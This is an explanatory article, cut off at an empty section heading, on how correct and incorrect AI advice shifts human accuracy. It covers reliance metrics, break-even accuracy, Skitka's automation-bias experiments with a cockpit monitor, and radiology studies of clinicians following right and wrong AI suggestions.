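# How correct and incorrect AI advice change human decisions

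## What it means for advice to help or harm

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, a score, an explanation or some evidence but leaves the final decision to them. One example is software that proposes a diagnosis from a photograph. Another is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing AI system behind ChatGPT, when a physician asks it what might be wrong with a patient. People tend to make better decisions with a decision aid than alone when its advice is right, and worse ones when it is wrong.

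A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and judges it harmless, but the software classifies it as cancerous. She usually defers to the software when they disagree, so she orders a biopsy. Her habit of deferring corrects a mistake if the mole is cancerous, but if it is harmless, she has abandoned a correct judgment and the patient undergoes an unnecessary procedure. She cannot tell which is the case when she decides.

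### Four outcomes of a disagreement

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to measure whether advice helps or harms. Participants answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. When a participant's first answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the advice, exactly one of them is right, and the participant either switches to the advice or keeps the first answer.

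| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Accepts the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects the advice | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Rejects the advice | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Accepts the advice | Over-reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over available contrary information. Human-factors researchers distinguish commission errors (doing something wrong because the system recommended it) from omission errors (missing a problem because the system did not flag it). Wickens, Clegg and colleagues draw a similar distinction between incorrect and missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*.

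These labels depend on results, so a person can over-rely while behaving sensibly. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some AI errors follow a pattern that a person might learn to spot, while others are random. When errors are purely random, the best policy is to follow the software every time if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) similarly define appropriate reliance as following a system where it is more accurate than humans. That standard suits someone writing a policy for using the software, but finding out how the advice affected people's decisions requires counting outcomes.

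The table leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If both answer "harmless" and the final answer is "harmless", nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the scheme in the table and ten used an older one, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have been wrong anyway. Published over-reliance rates may therefore measure different things.

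### Two rates, and what moves them

From the four outcomes Schemmer and colleagues build two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**: of the cases where the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

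Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. In the experiment, 200 people online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews were chosen so that the software was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the software's verdict had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. When they were first wrong and the software was right, they switched to the right answer less than a third of the time. When they were first right and the software was wrong, they gave up their answer about 28% of the time. Another group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.87%, but their RSR of 69.45% did not differ significantly from the first group's.

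Trust in the software was associated with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. Neither rate means much alone, because a person who accepts all advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates people's general willingness to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they tell cases apart. Greater willingness to accept advice raises RAIR but lowers RSR, so people can improve both rates only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

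Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice changes the task. They may stick to their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this helps to explain the low RAIR in their own experiment. The design is still standard, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 studies. When the advice is on the screen from the beginning, as it is in many workplaces, people may well accept more of it, both good and bad.

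### The net effect and the break-even point

To decide whether to buy the software, a clinic needs to know more than how often its doctors accept advice. It needs the unaided baseline, which is how accurate comparable people are on the same cases without the aid. Two differences follow from it. The gain on correct advice, G, is accuracy with the aid minus the unaided baseline, on cases where the AI is right. The loss on wrong advice, L, is the unaided baseline minus accuracy with the aid, on cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of all cases, people gain G in that share and lose L in the rest:

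change in human accuracy = pG − (1 − p)L

The change is zero when pG equals (1 − p)L. Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy, the AI accuracy at which total gains equal total losses and the aid leaves overall human accuracy where it was:

break-even accuracy = L / (G + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that G is 15 percentage points and L is 30. Break-even accuracy is then 30/45, or 66.7%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people gain 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points and lose 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, a net gain of 10.5 points. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, they gain 9 points and lose 12, a net loss of 3 points.

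A loss twice as large as the gain sounds like the work of a careless person. It need not be. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of an advised person, on the simplifying assumptions that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that nobody abandons an answer with which the AI agrees. Subtracting the person's unaided accuracy, h, from that formula leaves the net effect above, with

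G = (1 − h) × RAIR

L = h × (1 − RSR)

Suppose a dermatologist working alone is right 80% of the time. Advice can help her only on the 20% of cases she would get wrong, and it can hurt her only on the 80% she would get right. If she accepts conflicting advice 75% of the time when it is right and 37.5% of the time when it is wrong, her gain (G) is 15 percentage points and her loss (L) is 30. Her loss is twice her gain even though she accepts right advice twice as often as wrong advice. A novice who is right half the time and accepts advice at the same rates has a gain of 37.5 points and a loss of 18.75. The break-even accuracy is 66.7% for the dermatologist and 33.3% for the novice, so software must be more accurate to help the more skilled person. On a yes-or-no question, any software better than a coin toss would help the novice.

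The formula treats G and L as fixed while p varies, but in practice they may change with p. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands but does more harm when it falls the taller it is. If people check less as software improves, L rises along with p, and a break-even figure calculated for last year's version will be too low for this year's.

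Whether advice helps also depends on how much information the person and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who uses some of the same information as the AI but doesn't allow for the overlap. In the model, even a weak AI's advice always helps when the overlap is small. When the overlap is large, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than having no AI, and the more overlap there is, the more capable the AI must be to help. For example, an AI that repeats what the dermatologist has already noticed adds little knowledge but can still distort how she weighs the evidence.

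The formula also measures only accuracy. It gives a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equal weight, though the missed cancer does more harm, and it ignores the effort that goes into a decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a decision maker who would normally pay for diagnostic information before acting. In one example, the AI identifies the severe condition without error, but the decision maker stops gathering information after either result. The value of the decisions falls by about 17.6%, while the savings on information leave the decision maker better off overall. A clinic that pays for the tests and a patient who lives with the diagnosis could reasonably disagree about whether that advice helped.

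### Why the baseline must come from the same cases

Cases that AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on skin lesions, fake videos, news headlines and other material, and looked at cases where the AI and one unaided person disagreed. A second unaided person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, and only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong. The real gap in difficulty is probably wider than this, because in these disagreements the first person was by definition right whenever the AI was wrong.

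It is therefore a mistake to compare people's aided accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong with their average unaided accuracy on all cases. In another invented example, unaided people are right on 85% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. With the aid, they reach 90% and 40%, so G is 5, L is 10, and break-even accuracy is 66.7%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, overall unaided accuracy is 78%. An analyst who used that average as the baseline for both groups of cases would calculate G as 12, L as 38, and break-even accuracy as 76%.

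At the AI accuracy used in the test, the correct baselines and the average baseline both give a net gain of 2 points, because the two mistakes cancel. The analyst therefore sees no sign of a problem in the test. But when the analyst uses these numbers to predict the effect of an AI with 70% accuracy, the correct baselines give a gain of half a point, and the average baseline gives a loss of 3 points.

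The baseline must also come from people the AI has not influenced. Von Felten and colleagues had lay participants tell colds from influenza and dengue fever. They noticed that repeated advice could affect the answers participants gave on later patients before seeing the advice, so first answers from late in a session are not fully unaided.

### What a net average can hide

In the hotel-review experiment, participants without highlighting were right 55.50% of the time before the advice and 53.94% after it. Accuracy fell by only 1.56 points even though participants followed the software in roughly three out of ten cases where they had disagreed with it. They did so whether it was right or wrong, and the number of judgments it corrected nearly equaled the number it made wrong.

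The rate at which people follow advice is a poor measure of whether it helps them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and whose recommendations people follow 66.7% of the time. People are right in every case if they reject all the wrong recommendations and follow all the right ones, but in only 33.3% of cases if every recommendation they reject is right.

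Changing an aid can also raise one rate while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone, but RSR was lower with them than with no explanation. A higher combined score doesn't necessarily mean that people judge advice better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

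A net effect of zero can hide effects that matter in practice. For example, two clinics might use an AI that is right half the time, with G and L both equal to 2 points at the first clinic and 30 points at the second. The net effect is zero at both. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 40%, perhaps because the clinics have bought new cameras, the first clinic loses 0.4 points and the second loses 6. Even when the average doesn't change, the advice harms different patients from the ones it saves.

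### Beating the person and beating both

An aid helps a person if it raises their accuracy above the unaided baseline. Complementary performance is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone. The dermatologist who is right 80% of the time, with her gain of 15 points and loss of 30, shows how much the two standards can differ.

| AI alone | Dermatologist with the aid | Better than she is alone (80%)? | Better than both alone? |
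|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | No | No |
| 90% | 90.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | 92.75% | Yes | No |

The 95% software helps the dermatologist most, but it is also the one that would be more accurate without her. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person working with an AI outperforms the AI alone only if the number of wrong recommendations the person corrects exceeds the number of right ones the person rejects. As the AI improves, there are fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more right ones to reject by mistake. If the dermatologist's habits stay the same, she and the software reach complementary performance only when the software's accuracy is between 66.7% and about 90.9%.

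She could widen that range by choosing better when to follow the AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who has their own accuracy if they never follow the AI, has the AI's accuracy if they always follow it, and can beat both if they follow it selectively. The best rule is to follow the AI when one's own chance of being right is lower than the AI's accuracy. That requires people to know how likely they are to be wrong on each case. In the hotel-review experiment, neither group reached complementary performance.

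## Pilots in a simulator with an automated monitor

In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpit automation measured how an automated aid both helped and hurt performance, using software far simpler than an LLM. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task alone with people who had a computer to watch the instruments and recommend actions. The participants were 80 undergraduates, but working pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator.

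### The task

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a screen with four panels. In the first, a circle moved constantly, and participants used a joystick to keep it lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. The second was a map, on which they pressed a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a marker of that colour. The third held a set of gauges. If one gauge entered its red zone, participants pressed the button for that gauge, and if three were in the red at once, they pressed a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted. For half of the participants, the fourth panel displayed messages from an automated monitor, which announced each event and recommended a response.

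Each participant completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The monitor gave a correct prompt on 88 of these events. On six it displayed nothing, although a gauge had gone red or the aircraft had passed a marker. On the other six it displayed a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned participants beforehand that the monitor could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. Everyone in the monitor group remembered afterwards that the instruments were accurate.

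Participants could make omission errors when the monitor failed silently and commission errors when it gave a wrong directive. Skitka counts following a wrong directive as a commission error whether the person did so without checking it or despite seeing contrary information.

### Accuracy when the monitor worked and when it failed

The percentages below come from the average scores in Skitka's report.

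| Events | Number | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor prompted correctly | 88 | 94.4% correct | 81.6% correct |
| Monitor stayed silent | 6 | 59.3% noticed | 97.0% noticed |
| Monitor gave a wrong directive | 6 | 34.7% avoided the error | No comparison |
| All events | 100 | 88.7% | 83.7% |

When the monitor worked, people who used it did about 13 percentage points better than people without it. When it gave no alert, they missed 41% of the events, while the unaided group missed 3%. They followed its wrong directives 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

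Over all 100 events, the group with the monitor did 5 points better than the unaided group, because correct prompts were much more common than failures. The unaided group did better when the monitor was silent. Readers of the published article could easily conclude that the monitor made people worse at the task, because the abstract states that participants without automation outperformed those who had it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also reported the error rates without mentioning any benefit.

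These scores allow a rough estimate of break-even accuracy. Skitka gives no unaided score for the six events with wrong directives, but her overall totals imply that she counted all six as correct for the unaided group. On that assumption, correct advice raised scores by 12.7 points and wrong advice lowered them by 51.6 points, which puts break-even accuracy at about 80%. The monitor was right on 88% of events, so it helped overall. A monitor that was right on 75% would have lowered overall accuracy if people had responded to it the same way.

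The scoring makes that estimate less certain. Skitka counted any response to the silent events as a success, even the wrong button, but required the correct button on the other 88. This may be why unaided participants scored 97% on the silent events and only 82% on the others. The unaided group also received no wrong directives, so crediting it with a perfect score on the six events where the aid gave one may make the loss look larger than it was.

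### How omission errors arise

Without the monitor, people have to look at the gauges to find out that one has gone red. Those who have the monitor soon learn that a message almost always appears when this happens, so checking the gauges rarely tells them anything new. The moving circle needs constant correction, so they keep their attention on it. If a gauge goes red without a message, nothing prompts them to look at it, and ten seconds later it returns to normal, leaving no sign that it was red.

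The comparison between the groups supports part of this explanation. People without the monitor hardly ever missed the same six events, so the events were not too difficult to notice. But Skitka found no significant difference in how well the two groups tracked the circle, and people with the monitor should have tracked it better if their attention had simply moved there from the gauges. They also found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort. The monitor seems to have made people check the gauges less without improving the rest of their work.

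A second explanation is that people want to save effort. Skitka told Aviation Today, "People like to take short cuts", and an obvious one is to skip scanning instruments that nearly always agree with the monitor. People may stop scanning without deciding to, by looking a little less often after each stretch in which looking made no difference.

### How commission errors arise

A wrong directive is easier to catch in one respect, because the message signals when to check. The person only has to compare it with a gauge or the map. They can still go wrong by pressing the button without looking, by looking without taking in what the gauge shows, or by noticing the conflict but following the directive anyway. All three errors end in the same button press, so the experiment cannot show how often each occurred.

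Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treat attention as central to both omission and commission errors. They argue that a person can look at the right instrument and still fail to process what it shows, because the aid has already supplied an answer. This would explain how someone can make a commission error after checking. It would also explain a finding by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who studied pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays. The pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never been there when they described their decisions afterwards.

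The students followed the monitor when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought its directives were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their answers fit poorly with another possible explanation for siding with a computer, that people overestimate its competence. Aviation Today describes computers as authority figures that people assume to be smarter than themselves.

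Differences between participants suggest that their beliefs about the monitor still mattered. Those who felt more strongly that it helped them respond accurately made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors). Those who thought it often gave wrong directives made fewer errors. Skitka's summary reverses this second result, as if the people who found the monitor most reliable had made the fewest errors. These correlations don't establish that beliefs affected the number of errors, since people who catch more of the monitor's mistakes will naturally estimate that it makes more.

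Pilots faced a similar choice in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. The alerting system then displayed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

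### Sharing responsibility with a computer

People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka suspected that a computer could have the same effect as other group members. Participants who felt that the monitor let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Social loafing could produce either kind of error, because someone who regards the gauges as the monitor's job has less reason to scan them or to question a directive about them.

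In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the same task with the monitor, some alone and some as a pilot and co-pilot who were both responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the people working alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so the pilots had a distracted colleague, as real pilots often do.

The same experiment tested whether instructions would help. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect. Participants told to verify directives still followed an average of 3.31 out of six wrong ones, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. Only a third group, whose training explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, did better, averaging 2.59. Even this training did not reduce omission errors, probably because a directive can remind people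 of their training, but nothing prompts them to remember it when the automation fails silently.

People's own sense of accountability may matter more than accountability imposed on them. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. But the pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This comparison was post hoc, so those pilots may simply have been more careful in general.

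### Whether it was a mistake to rely on the monitor

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) gave the field its standard terms for these problems. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, for instance because it has given too many false alarms. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both partly to people misjudging how useful the automated and manual options are.

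Calling reliance "misuse" implies that people should have relied less, which is debatable given the scores. Someone who obeyed every message and ignored everything else would have handled 88 events correctly, more than the 83.7 that unaided people managed. Following the monitor was appropriate by the standard of He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, who count reliance as appropriate where the system is more accurate than humans.

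Skitka's answer is that participants had something better than the monitor. They knew that the gauges were always accurate, so when the two conflicted, the rational response was to follow the gauges. This settles which source to believe, but people discover a conflict only if they look, and looking has a cost. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth. If c is the cost of checking a directive, V is the cost of acting on a wrong one, and r is the share of directives that are right, then checking pays when

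c < (1 − r)V

With r at about 94%, a check is worth making only if the burden of making it is less than about 6% of the harm from a wrong action. The students had little at stake, since they earned course credit whatever their score, and they also had to follow a moving circle. A pilot about to shut down an engine has a great deal at stake and can look at another indicator in a few seconds. The objection is therefore a better excuse for the students than for the pilots, who condemned their own actions in their answers.

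Checking for wrong directives also took less effort than checking for silent failures. To be sure of catching every silent gauge failure, a participant had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or about 400 times over the session, and only four of the six silent failures involved gauges. Catching all six wrong directives took one look at the relevant instrument for each of 94 directives. If participants had been weighing effort against benefit, they should have caught more of the wrong directives than of the silent failures, but they caught fewer. That tradeoff may explain many of the omission errors, but it does not explain the commission errors well.

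The participants scored 88.7, less than a point above the score for always following the monitor. They corrected between five and six of its 12 failures but made errors on about five of the events it had prompted correctly.

### Whether the effect carries over to present AI tools

The monitor in these experiments gave short instructions about events that participants could verify on the same screen. An LLM's answer is often longer and harder to check, and people have no perfectly accurate gauge to check it against. Checking therefore takes more effort, which makes skipping it more tempting and more excusable.

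Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In a randomised experiment they describe, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Both results resemble what Skitka proposed for the cockpit. The effort result is the stronger evidence, because her own experiment did not vary how much work it took to avoid an error.

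Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance attributed to either an AI or other humans, and exactly half of the guidance was correct. The averages imply that people agreed with about 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the wrong guidance, which means they still judged about 57% of faces correctly when the guidance was wrong.

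People in an earlier study classified the same faces without guidance and were right a little over 70% of the time. Compared with that group, people scored roughly 5 percentage points higher with correct guidance and roughly 15 lower with wrong guidance. The true loss from wrong guidance may be smaller, because Pearson and colleagues chose faces that most of the earlier group had classified correctly, so a new unaided group might have scored lower.

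Participants followed the guidance about equally often whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from humans, which counts against the idea that people defer to computers in particular. Attitudes made a difference only in the AI group, where people with more positive views of AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. The guidance was invented for the experiment and was right half the time, which gave people little reason to stop checking. Every face came with guidance, so the experiment could reproduce commission errors but could not test whether people miss problems that an aid fails to flag.

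## Clinicians reading medical images

When software marks a shadow on a scan, radiologists can check the mark only against the scan itself, which they also have to interpret. They have no equivalent of the accurate gauges in Skitka's flight simulator, so their main protection against wrong advice is their own skill. Several experiments have measured how much protection that skill gives.

### Twelve wrong suggestions among 40 mammograms

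Radiologists grade mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on a scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the experimenters controlled. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes and experience levels below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

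| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with five months' experience graded mammograms almost as accurately as colleagues with nearly 11 years when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the beginners graded one mammogram in five correctly, and the most experienced group graded fewer than half correctly.

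The beginners rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own grading at two. They were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a grade, which in a clinic could send healthy women for needless tests.

### What the gap can show without a baseline

Nobody in the experiment graded mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The beginners' score of 19.8% therefore doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the beginners might have misgraded many of those 12 mammograms anyway.

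If the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult, the gap between the scores on the two sets equals the gain from correct advice plus the loss from wrong advice. For the beginners, that gap is about 60 percentage points. How much of it is gain and how much is loss depends on their unaided accuracy, as the two hypothetical baselines below show.

| Beginners' accuracy alone | Gain | Loss | Break-even accuracy | Net effect if 70% of suggestions are right |
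|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.7 points | 20.2 points | 34% | +21.7 points |
| 70% | 9.7 points | 50.2 points | 84% | −8.3 points |

Of the 40 suggestions in the second set, 70% were correct. The published scores could therefore come from a system that helped beginners a great deal or from one that made them perform worse.

The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had one version with a sound estimate and another with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version. Early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in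 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. The cases were the same, so differences in difficulty don't explain the 32-point gap. But no residents worked without an estimate, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from sound estimates helping and how much from misleading ones hurting.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) is cautious about results like these. The review concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, so it cannot show how large or lasting the harm is.

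### Clinicians with a biased model and a heatmap

Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society whose journal published the experiment, that teaching users how a system produces its results could reduce automation bias. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a 2023 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, and their experiment did include a baseline.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read short accounts of real patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, the nine cases began with two without AI, followed by six with an AI's predictions and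 one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

Some predictions came from a standard model that the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others came from models they had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia likely in patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. With the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the prediction.

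The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without heatmaps, the biased models did harm mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that their patients didn't have. This lowered specificity, the share of people without a condition whom clinicians correctly clear.

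These changes only approximate the gain and loss defined earlier. The 2.9-point gain includes cases where the reasonably accurate model was wrong, so the gain on its correct predictions was probably larger. The baseline is also imperfect, because each clinician judged different patients with and without AI and always started with the unaided cases.

We can estimate from these figures that biased predictions would cancel the benefit of the standard model if they made up about 20% of all predictions without heatmaps, or about 33% with them. The apparent advantage of heatmaps rests on differences of about two points or less, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance.

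A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model inferred from it. To reject a biased prediction, a clinician has to see that the highlighted area is irrelevant, take this as a sign that the prediction is unsound, and return to their own reading of the case. The participants were people who treat patients, and imaging specialists might have understood the heatmaps better.

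Heatmaps also add little when the AI's advice is mostly correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The improvement from the heatmaps was not statistically significant.

### False alarms on brain scans

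A small experiment on cerebral aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, provides the clearest measurement of both gain and loss from AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers examine each of 20 scans once with commercial detection software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. The readers first saw five examples in which the software was right, and they were instructed to look at its marks before the original images.

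| Readers (three in each group) | Aneurysms found alone | Aneurysms found with AI | False-alarm sites rated "certainly not present" alone | Same sites with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 69% | 100% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 97% | 97% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Neuroradiologists | 94% | 97% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The residents found every aneurysm with the software's help, after missing almost a third on their own. They also became far less willing to dismiss its false alarms. They recommended follow-up imaging for 22 out of 30, compared with 10 when they saw the same sites unmarked. The radiologists' ratings shifted less, and the change was not statistically significant. The neuroradiologists' rate of firm dismissals didn't change.

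Whether this trade-off is worthwhile for the residents depends on how rare aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues put their prevalence at about 2%, so even accurate software can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the software reads scans from 1,000 patients, marks all 20 with an aneurysm, and wrongly marks 49 of the 980 without one. If residents responded as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms and recommend about 20 more unnecessary follow-ups.

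If every mistake counted equally, the software would make the readers perform worse. It would help on balance if missing an aneurysm did more than about three times as much harm as a needless follow-up. The readers overwhelmingly thought that misses mattered far more than needless follow-ups. All but one of the residents' 22 recommendations were for an MRI, so the false alarms hardly ever led them to propose the more invasive catheter examination.

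Readers also took less time per scan with the software. Residents' average fell from 228 to 164 seconds, and neuroradiologists' fell from 154 to 118. The software barely changed how many aneurysms the neuroradiologists found.

Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark from the AI for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm, so the AI could change their decisions without changing their beliefs. This pressure would probably be stronger in a hospital, where a patient could sue, than in an experiment.

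### Why beginners often gain and lose the most

Beginners can gain more from AI advice because they have more mistakes to correct. Working alone, the residents missed 31% of the aneurysms, while the two experienced groups missed between 3% and 6%. Even perfect advice could therefore add no more than six percentage points to the neuroradiologists' detection rate.

Beginners usually have fewer right answers to give up, so their larger loss needs another explanation. In the aneurysm experiment, the residents were just as good as the neuroradiologists at dismissing the false-alarm sites when the sites were unmarked. They lost more because they abandoned more of those correct judgments. Their firm dismissals fell from 19 to seven, while the neuroradiologists had 19 both times.

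The residents' willingness to accept advice produced both effects. They accepted the software's marks on aneurysms they had missed, but often also accepted its marks on normal arteries, because they lacked the knowledge to tell correct marks from false ones. Dusunceli Atman's study suggests that this knowledge develops with training. On a five-point scale, advanced residents' median confidence in misleading risk estimates was one, compared with three for early-stage residents.

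Deferring can still be sensible for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. At the rates Dratsch measured, beginners would correctly grade about 62% of a set in which 70% of the suggestions were right, whereas copying every suggestion would score 70%. The very experienced group would score about 71%, barely better than copying.

If the AI in an experiment is always right, participants who simply defer to it can appear skilled. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye, first without and then with an AI's annotations. In 339 cases, a physician initially missed a subtle pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around the lung. After seeing the annotation, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these cases (62%). This is a large gain, but the annotations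 were always correct, so a physician who followed every one would have appeared perfect. The results are also hard to interpret because in 30% of the pairs of answers, the one given before the annotation and the one given after it contradicted each other.

### Whether experience protects

The neuroradiologists were not swayed by false alarms, and the advanced residents in Dusunceli Atman's study scored 89.3% with misleading estimates and 90.7% with sound ones. But the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who had been reading mammograms for nearly 11 years, scored 45.5% when the suggestions were wrong. The residents were still in training, so years of practice alone cannot explain the difference.

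The type of judgment probably matters. BI-RADS grades run along a scale, so a radiologist who would have chosen category 2 may see a suggested 3 as a reasonable second opinion. A falsely flagged aneurysm is usually something a neuroradiologist can identify, such as a loop in an artery. The misleading risk estimates were even easier to reject. They differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points and appeared beside a written description of the findings.

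The missing baseline could also account for part of the disagreement. Dratsch's experienced radiologists may have made some of their errors because the 12 mammograms were difficult, rather than because of the suggestions. The evidence of complete protection comes from only three neuroradiologists and ten residents.

Doctors' own skill may also fade when they use an aid every day. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. After AI became routine, the share of unaided examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Something else that changed over the same period may explain the drop. But if doctors do get worse at working unaided, an aid would look more useful partly for that reason.

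### Cancers that the software doesn't mark

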